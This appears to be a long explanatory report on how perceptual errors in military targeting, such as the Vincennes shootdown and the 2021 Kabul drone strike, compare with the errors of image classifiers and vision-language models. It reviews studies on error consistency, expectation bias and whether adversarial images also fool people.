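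The explanation is likely but not certain. The inquiry also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have read out only the aircraft's distance, which listeners took for altitude, or swapped the two numbers himself. Such a slip is plausible because the recorded figures nearly matched when the aircraft was 12 nautical miles away at 12,370 feet, and the distance was falling as the altitude rose. Expectation could still have played a part, since people waiting for a dive are less likely to question falling numbers.

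Memory may also have exaggerated the gap. One controller remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles, but the tapes show the aircraft at that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. Three other people supported the coordinator's account of a descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently, and their agreement adds little if they did not.

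The correct altitude was also available to people who did not check it. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so he relied on his senior air warfare officer. That officer had a read-out on the console directly in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick glance at it would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer instead accepted the reports of people he trusted, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

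The reviewers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone led Rogers to fire, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Rogers had less than five minutes between learning of the contact and the last moment he thought he could safely fire. The inquiry concluded that he might not have fired if he had used only the information from the ship's combat system.

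Crowe's argument shows why it matters which false belief a given fact would have corrected. A second transponder query, aimed at the aircraft's actual position, would have undermined the identification as an F-14, and checking the altitude read-out would have disproved the dive. Neither would have proved that the aircraft was harmless. Only a reply from the pilot or a visual identification from a friendly aircraft could have come close to that, and Rogers had neither. The aircraft did not answer his warnings, but this was weak evidence of hostility, because an airliner whose crew was not listening would also have been silent.

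The remaining facts were each weak evidence that the aircraft was civilian. It was inside a civilian airway and using a transponder code that airliners use. It was also climbing steadily and emitting no detectable radar, which persuaded the captain of the Sides. Some of his crew judged that it was carrying pilgrims and said they had told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. On the Vincennes, the missing radar signal made Rogers hold fire at 20 miles, but he also knew that an F-14 could attack with its radar off. The missing signal was still at least slight evidence that the aircraft was civilian, since an attacking fighter would sometimes have had its radar on.

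Hours after the aircraft was shot down, the ship's situation report still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet. Crowe's first public account repeated several of the errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his account with the inquiry's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, but the inquiry found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at no more than 475 miles per hour.

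### The Kabul drone strike

Lack of time does not explain every error of this kind. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Intercept (2021) reported that American forces had watched the target, Ahmadi, from the air for eight hours.

Three days before the U.S. drone strike in Kabul, a suicide bomber at the city's airport killed 13 American troops and, according to The Washington Times (2021), more than 170 Afghan civilians. Khan (2023) recounts in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* that officials then received intelligence that another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. When analysts saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound, they began to follow it.

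Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one of 100,000 cars in the city carries a bomb, that the warning is correct, and that one car in 20 is a white Corolla. Seeing that a particular car is a white Corolla raises the odds that it is the bomber's from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,000. Even if the warning was true, the match alone would give little reason to suspect this car. Most of the remaining suspicion had to come from the compound and from what the driver did next, and the belief about the compound was itself uncertain.

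Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and found "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes, can make people misread what they see or fail to look for contrary evidence. The strike team believed it was watching a terrorist handling bombs, but Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. If the team took his ordinary movements for preparations, each hour of watching would have strengthened its false belief instead of weakening it.

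Said's review is harder to assess than the Vincennes inquiry because his full report is classified. *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report*, published by Just Security, notes that the official fact sheet is only one page long. The New York Times later obtained portions of a separate investigation by US Central Command. According to Common Dreams, those portions give detailed examples of how assumptions and biases led to the strike.

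The strike team also missed a child who was visible on the surveillance video two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Said thought that analysts could easily have missed the child at the time. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reported that his own team worked from the same data and intelligence as the strike team, so the sensors had collected the necessary image. But his team had weeks to study it and knew what had happened, so the fact that they found a child does not establish that an analyst watching live should have done so.

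As with the Vincennes, different facts would have undermined different beliefs. Knowing who employed Ahmadi would have cast serious doubt on the idea that he was a bomber, but a camera could not show that, so someone would have had to find it out. Seeing the child would have shown that the strike was about to kill a civilian, which is a separate reason to stop. It would not have disproved that Ahmadi was a bomber, since a bomber can have children nearby.

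Here too, the false account persisted after evidence contradicted it. Common Dreams reported that the Central Command documents show analysts warned within minutes that civilians may have been killed, and judged within three hours that at least three children had died. Officials at first said publicly that there were "no indications" of civilian harm.

### Machines that answer from expectation

Such errors may seem distinctively human, because nobody can give a plain image classifier a false report. It cannot receive a warning about a white Corolla, and its output for a given picture is the same on a tense day as on a quiet one. It does have expectations of a sort, since it learned from its training data how common each label is and which backgrounds go with it.

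Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words. They are trained on vast amounts of text as well as pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether what a model has learned can override what an image shows. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma, a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo or an extra row to a chessboard. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and compared the answers with both the picture and common knowledge.

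The five models, all leading systems in early 2025, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers were what common knowledge would suggest. They did worst on animals and game boards, with about 2% correct on each. When asked direct questions, such as whether the five-legged puma was an animal with four legs, they answered correctly 25% of the time.

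These answers may be reasonable. If only one puma photograph in a million shows five legs, and the visual evidence favours five legs by a thousand to one, then by Bayes' rule four legs is still a thousand times more likely. On that view, the models reasoned soundly from the premise that odd images are rare, which was false only because the researchers had filled the test with them.

Other results count against this generous reading. A reasoner with a strong prior should change it after seeing several five-legged pumas, but example pictures did not help, and some models questioned whether the examples were valid. Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference. When Vo and colleagues trained a simple program to read the number of legs from the models' internal encoding of the picture, it was right 95% of the time, so the models had the information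 but did not use it properly. Similarly, the officer passed on a false report while the altitude was on his console. The two cases are alike only in where the information was lost, because stress and fatigue had no part in the models' errors.

The object's background contributed to the error. When the researchers removed or replaced the backgrounds, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers that matched the models' expectations fell from 76% to 35%. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by two to six points. This was the experiment's closest equivalent to a misleading briefing, and its effect was small. The models' expectations came mostly from general knowledge, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had specific beliefs about that morning.

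People who took the same test under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96%, so even their lowest scores were well above the models' average. A hurried person may miss a fifth leg, but a model that keeps missing it after a warning and several examples is making an error few people would share.

Optical illusions show the difference between human and machine errors more clearly. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. The models had learned the illusion and its answer. When the researchers made the two circles different sizes, the models still tended to call them equal. They were repeating the learned answer, whereas people misjudge the original illusion because of how it looks. An error can therefore be alien even when it comes from expectation, as human errors do.

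Models that write out their reasoning before answering gave the expected answer less often when they reasoned for longer, but their accuracy peaked at about 40% and then declined. Models trained to count did better, at 36% on average, and gave the expected answer about half as often. GPT-5 and Grok-4, released later in 2025, showed similar weaknesses. These rates are for 2025 models and may not hold for later ones, but they are enough to show that models, like people, can answer from expectation rather than from what is in front of them.

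A model can also answer a question about an image wrongly for reasons unrelated to expectation, such as failing to recognise the object, or recognising it but lacking the relevant fact. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these two causes in four smaller models with public weights. They asked about landmarks, celebrities, logos, paintings and species, and discarded any question that a model could answer from a blank picture.

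For each remaining question, they checked whether the model could identify the object by accepting its correct name and rejecting three wrong ones. If the model passed but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the object's name in the question. A correct answer this time suggested that the model had learned the fact but had not retrieved it from the picture alone, while another wrong answer suggested that it had not learned the fact. One model placed the Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, in Beijing, and its answers to the check suggested that it had misidentified the building as the Forbidden City. Another correctly identified a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong continent for it.

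Most errors occurred after the model had recognised the object. On the species questions, failure to recognise the object accounted for 6% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. The models recognised the species but seemed to lack the relevant fact in 51% to 64% of cases, and failed to retrieve a fact they had learned in a further 13% to 21%. The pattern was similar but weaker for the more famous subjects. Anyone counting only wrong answers would have attributed all of these errors to poor vision.

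A model can pass the yes-or-no check with only a rough identification of the object, and the researchers warn against treating their categories of failure as true causes. They could predict fairly well from the model's internal state, before it answered, whether it would recognise the object, but they could barely do better than chance at telling whether it lacked a fact or had failed to retrieve it. For a military system, the distinction between recognition errors and knowledge errors would decide whether engineers should improve the camera and the image training or correct the information the model has learned about objects.

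### Looking without noticing

People also make errors that machines don't necessarily make. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something plainly visible because attention is on another task. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. In the last case they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not see it.

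Eye tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at its location. "Never looked at" therefore has to include evidence that a person's eyes passed over without the person noticing it. The radiologists missed the gorilla despite their expertise because they were looking for something else. They were not in combat, had received no false report, and had no reason to expect a gorilla or to rule one out.

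A program built to find nodules would not report the gorilla either, but only because its makers gave it no label for one. An ordinary image classifier applies the same calculation even when something elsewhere in the picture is more interesting. A second program, built to flag anything unusual, could examine the same scan without the first task distracting it. However, context seems to mislead vision-language models. In another of the 2025 tests, models had to count the shapes in the one cell that broke a grid's regular pattern. They were right only 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers matched the count suggested by the surrounding pattern.

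In Kabul, the output of a program that only marked every person in the video would not have depended on which car was being followed or on any theory about its driver. The program might have detected the child, depending on how clearly the child appeared, but an analyst would still have had to notice the mark and act on it within two minutes.

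## How to measure whether machines and people make the same errors

Researchers give a classifier and a person the same images and compare their answers image by image to find out how often their errors coincide. Single cases can't show this, though they can show that the two fail for different reasons.

Accuracy measures how many errors an analyst and a classifier make, but not whether they make them on the same images. If each labels 90 of 100 images correctly, they may have mislabeled the same ten images, or the classifier may have mislabeled ten that the analyst labeled correctly.

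### Agreement beyond chance

The usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare people who rate the same items. Two observers agree on an image if both label it correctly or both label it wrongly. Error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

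Expected agreement is how often two unrelated observers with these accuracies would agree by chance. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂),

which is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. For two observers who are each 90% accurate, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. If they agree on 82% of images, κ is 0. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. On 1,000 images each of them makes 100 errors, so κ also corresponds to a number of shared errors.

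| Observed agreement | κ | Errors in common, out of 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.11 | 0 |
| 82% | 0 | 10 |
| 91% | 0.5 | 55 |
| 100% | 1 | 100 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ, the measure of error consistency, a more intuitive meaning. If one observer copies some of the other's answers and answers the rest independently, and the two are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers copied. For example, if each observer gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and κ is 0.5, they would share about 55 errors, 50 in the copied half and five by chance in the other half.

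κ is harder to interpret when one observer is more accurate than the other. Suppose a person is right on 75% of images and a classifier on 95%, and the person also gets wrong every image that the classifier gets wrong. None of the classifier's errors is alien by this person's standard. But the two disagree on the 20% of images that only the person gets wrong, so observed agreement is 80%. Expected agreement is 72.5%, which makes κ only 0.27. If the classifier were perfect, κ would be 0 whatever the person's accuracy. A low κ can therefore mean that a machine makes different errors from people, or only that it makes fewer errors.

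### The same image, a different wrong label

Error consistency treats all wrong labels alike. If an analyst and two classifiers all fail on the same four images and label everything else correctly, every pair has the same error consistency, even if their wrong labels differ. Xu and colleagues therefore also use misclassification agreement, which compares the labels two observers gave to the images they both got wrong.

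| Correct label | Analyst | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | Launcher | Launcher | Bus |
| Lorry | Launcher | Launcher | Hut |
| Bus | Lorry | Lorry | Launcher |
| Hut | Bus | Lorry | Lorry |

Both classifiers have an error consistency of 1 with the analyst, because they fail on the same images. But A gives the same wrong label as the analyst on three of the four images, and B never does. Misclassification agreement uses the same formula as κ, with expected agreement calculated from how often each observer used each label on these images. For A, expected agreement is 37.5%, so the result is (0.75 − 0.375) ÷ 0.625, or 0.6. For B, expected agreement is 25% and the result is −0.33. Four images are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference matters for targeting, because mistaking a lorry for a launcher could lead to an attack and mistaking it for a bus probably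 would not.

### Early networks erred like one another

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 networks, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Ten people classified the altered pictures, which were line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

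On the images with mismatched shape and texture, the average κ between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, a network from 2012. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. On all three kinds of altered picture, the networks' errors were more alike than people's errors were. More accurate networks made more humanlike errors on the silhouettes, but not on the line drawings or the mismatched images.

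Differences in accuracy explain part of this. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, and that gap alone limits κ to about 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low values from 2020 at least partly to such gaps. But the limit is far above zero, so a gap of this size would not by itself lower κ to the levels that Geirhos and colleagues found on the mismatched images.

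Another possible explanation is that people have seen more. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15, nine adults, and five networks whose training sets ranged from 1.3 million to 3.6 billion images. If shared errors came from long experience, young children should make different errors from adults.

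On pictures speckled with black and white dots, people of different ages made errors more like each other's than like those of neural networks. The average κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.361 between age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. The youngest children knew fewer objects, and recognised only 36% of clear pictures of clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but on the speckled pictures they tended to fail where adults failed. Some of the networks were as accurate as people on distorted pictures, although the 0.127 average also includes two networks that were much less accurate.

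The networks' errors were not much alike either. Their average κ peaked at 0.18, far below the values from 2020. Huber and colleagues deliberately chose networks with very different amounts of training data, which may account for this. A force should therefore not assume that any two classifiers will fail together, or separately, without testing the pair. The human figures are rough, because only three adults took each version of the test and some pairs of observers had as few as 20 images in common.

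### Difficulty on a human scale

Averaging over all kinds of distortion can hide large differences in difficulty. A little blur may barely affect people's accuracy, while heavy noise may reduce them to guessing, and the settings for blur and noise have no common unit. In 2026, Xu and colleagues used human accuracy as the unit. They took existing results for 65 distortion conditions, each a single type of distortion at a single strength, with four people per condition.

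For each condition they calculated

difficulty score = (*l*₁ − *l*₀) ÷ *s*₀,

where *l*₁ is people's average accuracy on the distorted pictures, *l*₀ is their average on clear ones, and *s*₀ is the spread of their results on clear ones. They first converted each accuracy *a* to ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)), which stretches the scale near 100%, where scores would otherwise bunch together. On clear pictures the converted scores averaged 2.14, equivalent to about 89% accuracy, with a spread of 0.28. If a distortion cut everyone's accuracy to 75%, the converted score would be 1.10 and the difficulty score about −3.7.

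A statistical model that looks for clusters sorted the scores into four ranges.

| Range | People's accuracy | How alike people's errors are |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | High, as on clear pictures | Too few errors to tell much |
| Near | Moderately reduced | They fail on many of the same images and often choose the same wrong label |
| Far | Much lower, at a rate that depends on the distortion | They still share some failures, but fewer wrong labels |
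| Extreme | No better than guessing | Hardly alike at all |

Difficulty shaped people's errors more than the type of distortion did. In the near range, a distortion often hid the true object and suggested a particular alternative, so several people chose the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues call this a "false lead". On pictures with very low contrast, however, people largely agreed on which ones they could not recognise but not on what those pictures seemed to show.

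Machines and people give some of the same wrong labels. In the near range, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement. The overlap was especially clear for a distortion that gives every image the same balance of coarse and fine detail. When a model and a person both misclassified such an image, they often gave the same wrong label, so a fair number of machine errors are fully humanlike. The models still differed from people in which images they failed on.

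Xu and colleagues tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches; vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture from the start; and CLIP and BLIP, which were trained on pictures paired with text. To rank the models, the researchers averaged each model's two agreement scores with people and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people in that condition. Agreement between people is called the human ceiling because a machine can hardly be expected to match people better than they match one another.

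| Range | Order of the families, most humanlike first |
|---|---|
| Near | CLIP and BLIP, then convolutional networks, then vision transformers |
| Far | CLIP and BLIP level with vision transformers, then convolutional networks |

CLIP and BLIP were not clearly ahead of convolutional networks in the near range, but the ranking of the models below them clearly changed with the level of distortion. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures, yet their errors were the least humanlike under mild distortion. Convolutional networks scored well on error consistency with people under mild distortion, but their scores fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. This may be because they depend heavily on texture, which mild distortion leaves partly intact. A test on slightly degraded images would therefore be a poor guide to how a military classifier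 errs in thick smoke.

The ranking does not establish that a model's design causes its errors. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers were trained on the same collection of about 1.3 million photographs, while CLIP was trained on a far larger and more varied one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of design and training.

No model reached the human ceiling overall. One person's error on a distorted picture predicted another person's error on it better than it predicted any model's.

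### Newer models and the ceiling

The 31 models did not include the large commercial systems of 2026. Other recent work suggests that models could reach the ceiling on at least some tests. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduced a set of distorted images designed to challenge models trained on web-scale data, found κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people.

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) raised the κ between people and a large version of CLIP from 0.28 to 0.37 by blurring the test pictures, without retraining the model. They say this halves the remaining gap to the human ceiling. The previous record was 0.31, held by Imagen. Other researchers had suggested that Imagen's errors were humanlike because it had learned to generate pictures instead of only labelling them. Wolff and colleagues noticed that it also shrank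 every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they shrank CLIP's pictures to that size and enlarged them again, CLIP's κ rose to 0.35.

Blur makes a classifier's errors more humanlike, and one proposed explanation is that people see mostly coarse detail when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. If so, part of the measured difference between people and machines came from giving machines detail that people had no time to take in. An analyst who can study a photograph for ten minutes can take in that detail too, so the amount of blur that best matches human errors in this test would probably be wrong for the analyst's task. Fine detail may also be what distinguishes a launcher from a lorry, so blurring could make the classifier worse at the job.

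*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes and compared their answers with published answers from ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of those also matched or exceeded the human ceiling for error consistency, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The other 30 fell short, with a median of 78% of the ceiling.

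This is the best evidence so far that a machine can be more accurate than people and still fail on the same pictures. However, the test was a favourable one, because silhouettes were already the one kind of altered picture on which better networks made more humanlike errors in 2020. A silhouette has no texture or background, so a model cannot rely on many of the cues that people would ignore. The values for the four leading models are also uncertain because the test used only 80 pictures. The 30 models that fell short may have done so partly because of their higher accuracy, which limits κ even when a model makes no strange errors.

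Athreya and Malladi also asked the models to pick the odd one out among three colours or three objects and compared their choices with people's. The rankings on different tasks were only loosely related, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62, so a model that resembles people in recognising silhouettes may not resemble them in judging which vehicles look alike.

### Fewer errors, but not necessarily more humanlike ones

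Models now describe ordinary scenes about as well as people do. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The study used 100 everyday photographs and 100 film stills of complex social situations. Twenty people described each image, and other people voted for the best description. The researchers then measured how similar in meaning each of the other descriptions was to the winner.

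On the film stills, the four older models' descriptions were worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while the five newer models' descriptions came close to the highest-ranked human ones. The newer models did about as well on 100 further images that had never been online, so they were not merely recalling films from their training data.

The researchers then looked for five kinds of error:

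- Detection: the model misses a relevant object.
- Recognition: it sees the object but misidentifies it, as when one model took a wall lamp for a gun.
- Hallucination: it mentions something that is not there.
- Scene understanding: it recognises a relevant object but leaves it out of the description.
- Spatial dependence: its description depends on different parts of the image from those that people's descriptions depend on.

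In the newer models, only spatial dependence remained common. To measure it, the researchers covered a third of the image at a time and recorded how much each description changed. If covering the left side changed people's descriptions most but covering the right side changed the model's most, the two were relying on different parts of the scene. Each comparison used only three covered versions of an image, so the result for any one image is rough. A model can rely on different parts of an image than people do and still describe it correctly, so spatial dependence is more a difference in method than a mistake.

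The study shows that errors have become rarer, but not whether the remaining ones are humanlike. It used the best human description as the standard and did not check whether people and models failed on the same images. The images were also unaltered, so they usually contained what a model would predict. The pumas in the 2025 tests had been given a fifth leg to make such predictions wrong, and models kept describing them as four-legged.

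### How much the numbers can bear

As models improve, their errors become harder to compare with people's because there are fewer of them. Suppose a person and a classifier are each 99% accurate on 1,000 images. Each makes ten errors, and every error they share raises κ by about 0.1, so a difference of two or three shared errors could change whether the classifier looks humanlike or alien. Researchers distort images largely to produce enough errors to study, but errors on distorted images may not resemble the rare errors on clear ones.

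Even with plenty of errors, κ is imprecise. Klein and colleagues calculated that with 400 images, the range of plausible values around a measured κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference researchers have found between people and machines. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, never more than 90%. When they reanalysed earlier results for 52 models, people still resembled one another more than the models resembled people, but no model was clearly distinguishable from the ones ranked next to it. A buyer could not rely on a small difference in κ to choose between two classifiers.

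The largest obstacle to applying these results in war is the pictures used in the tests. Most tests used 16 everyday categories, which include aeroplanes, boats and trucks but also cats, ovens and clocks. Anyone can tell an aeroplane from a clock, but it takes training to tell one armoured vehicle from another in a radar image. Infrared and radar images also lack many of the cues people have learned from everyday sight, so people may be misled in the same ways less often, and the human ceiling could be much lower. Overhead photographs are closer to everyday ones, and Murlidaran and Eckstein cite earlier work comparing people and models on aerial scenes.

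A test for military use would need several trained analysts to label the same sensor images in the time they would have on duty. If the analysts rarely mislabeled the same images, a low κ between an analyst and a classifier would not be evidence that the classifier's errors were alien.

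## Whether images that fool machines also fool people

A test that compares labels can miss much of what people perceive. Someone who correctly calls an altered picture "dog" may still have noticed something slightly catlike in it without being able to say so. If so, some of the apparent difference between alien and humanlike errors comes from how researchers test people.

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, put this objection in general terms. They argue that a machine's output can be read directly, but much human perception is partial or unconscious and is missed when people are asked to describe what they perceive. They studied adversarial speech, which a speech-recognition program transcribes as words but people hear as noise. In earlier work, no listener had transcribed such recordings. They ran five experiments with easier tasks and recruited 100 people for each.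 Listeners could tell the recordings from the same recordings played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase and answer simple sums.

This example supports the objection, because each recording began as real speech. A program had removed features that the recogniser did not need, but the words remained, and the machine transcribed them correctly. In contrast, when a photograph of a dog is altered to make a classifier answer "cat", there is no cat in the picture. Experiments with pictures therefore have to meet a higher standard, by showing that the alteration pushes people towards the machine's wrong answer.

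### Altered photographs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether images altered to fool networks also fool people. They used three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each picture so that a group of ten networks would give it the other label in its pair. To match human sight more closely, they added a layer to the networks that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then saw a flickering pattern, and pressed one of two buttons to choose a label.

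The alterations moved colour values by up to 32 steps on the 255-step scale, which is enough to see. They might therefore have caused errors simply by making the pictures harder to make out, and the researchers used two controls to check:

- They turned the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount of noise the same but changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more errors with the alteration the right way up, although the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes.
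- They offered only wrong answers. People saw, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted label more than half the time in all three pairs of classes, and poor picture quality cannot explain that preference.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the alteration raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, compared with the same alteration turned upside down. Its first experiment has the same number of people in each condition as the 2018 study, so it appears to report the same data and should not count as a replication.

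People with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Given time, the brain's feedback connections, which these networks lack, may protect people. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable to other alterations that nobody can find by attacking a network built so differently from a brain. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. The networks' errors resemble those of people who see an image for only a fifteenth of a second, and an analyst with a minute to look would rarely make them.

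Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the alterations to between 2 and 16 steps. In each of three experiments, about 390 people viewed two versions of one picture side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a named object. In the most informative experiment, neither version showed that object. For example, one version of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked to choose the more catlike picture in some blocks of trials and the more trucklike one in others. Their choices shifted with the question, so they were not just picking whichever picture looked more distorted.

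Across the three experiments, people chose the version the networks favoured about 53% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even alterations of two steps had a measurable effect. At that size, people in the omelette-style experiment followed the alteration on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to create it.

Experiments in this field offer different numbers of answer choices, but the formula for error consistency can put their results on one scale if expected agreement is set to the rate that guessing would give. The result is agreement beyond chance. If an alteration determines the answer on some trials and the person guesses on the rest, this equals the share of trials that the alteration determines. For the two-step alterations, that share is 4% for people and about 71% for the network.

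Even the 4% comes from a task designed so that the real object could not guide the answer. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues simply asked them to classify single pictures altered by 16 steps. People and networks are both sensitive to these alterations, but people's sensitivity is too weak to override the rest of the picture, so the error itself remains alien.

If alterations contain patterns found in ordinary photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, people might be expected to respond to them a little. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly conclude that both people and networks pick up subtle statistical regularities in natural images. In a further experiment, 396 people compared alterations made with a convolutional network and with a transformer. They found the transformer's alterations, which tended to follow the edges of objects, more convincing.

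### Guessing the machine's answer

Other research tested whether people could work out how certain pictures had fooled machines. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. Many of the pictures were the patterns and static that Nguyen and colleagues had made. Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people, and mainly reported how many people did better than chance.

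Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often people's answers matched the machine's. The last column below shows their figures converted to the common scale.

| Pictures and task | People who beat chance | Answers that matched the machine's | Expected by chance | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
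| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% | 48% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% | 23% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Static: match one of eight pictures to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digits: guess the machine's digit | 89% | 16% | 11% | 6% |
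| Photographs with noise in one corner | 87% | 73% | 50% | 47% |
| Objects with an altered surface | 83% | 60% | 50% | 19% |

Agreement looks nearly universal in the second column but not in the last. With 48 labels to choose from, guessing would produce an average of one match in 48 pictures, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the machine. They also counted half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of people guessing at random would pass this test. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on at least half the pictures.

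People clearly beat chance, though, and Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people did so by using rough cues such as colour to rule out labels. One picture, which a network confidently labelled "volcano", showed a glowing orange curve. Someone choosing between "volcano" and three random labels needs only to notice that volcanoes can glow orange. So the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, because those can have a glowing curve too. Across ten pictures, 100 people given such competing labels agreed with the machine 28.5% of the time, while another 100 given random alternatives agreed 49.8% of the time. Chance was 25% for both groups.

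Both sets of alternatives bias the results. Random labels make the machine's answer easy to find, while Dujmović and colleagues chose competing labels by eye because they fitted the pictures. Zhou and Firestone had tried to avoid this problem by using the machine's second choice as the alternative, which gave 23%. But the machine was often more than 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice may not have been the label most likely to tempt a person.

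The choice of picture mattered as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had made five patterns for each label, and a separate group of 100 people picked the most and least convincing of the five. When the alternative labels were random, people chose the network's label far more often than chance for the most convincing patterns and less often than chance for the least convincing, though the network was equally confident about both. If the network's category "penguin" had closely matched people's, every pattern it labeled a penguin should have looked to them at least somewhat like one.

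Dujmović and colleagues also made their own pictures of static, using a standard attack on two networks. People chose which of three such pictures matched a label, with photographs of the object as a guide. They performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better than chance on any single picture. Zhou and Firestone's pictures of static had produced better results, but they noted that each picture seemed on close inspection to contain a small "object".

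Another experiment used 20 pictures that ten networks labelled alike. People did not tend to make the same errors, even though the networks shared them. Any two of the networks agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, but a person choosing among competing labels agreed with a network only about 10% of the time, well below the 25% expected by chance.

### Guessing a label and seeing an object

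A person who has some idea of which cues a machine uses can guess its answer without sharing its error, which would mean taking the picture for the same wrong thing. When Zhou and Firestone asked people "What is this?" instead of "What did the machine answer?", agreement stayed at 10%. This suggests that people were doing much the same thing in both cases. They may have really seen what the machine had labelled, or they may have treated both questions as a matching game.

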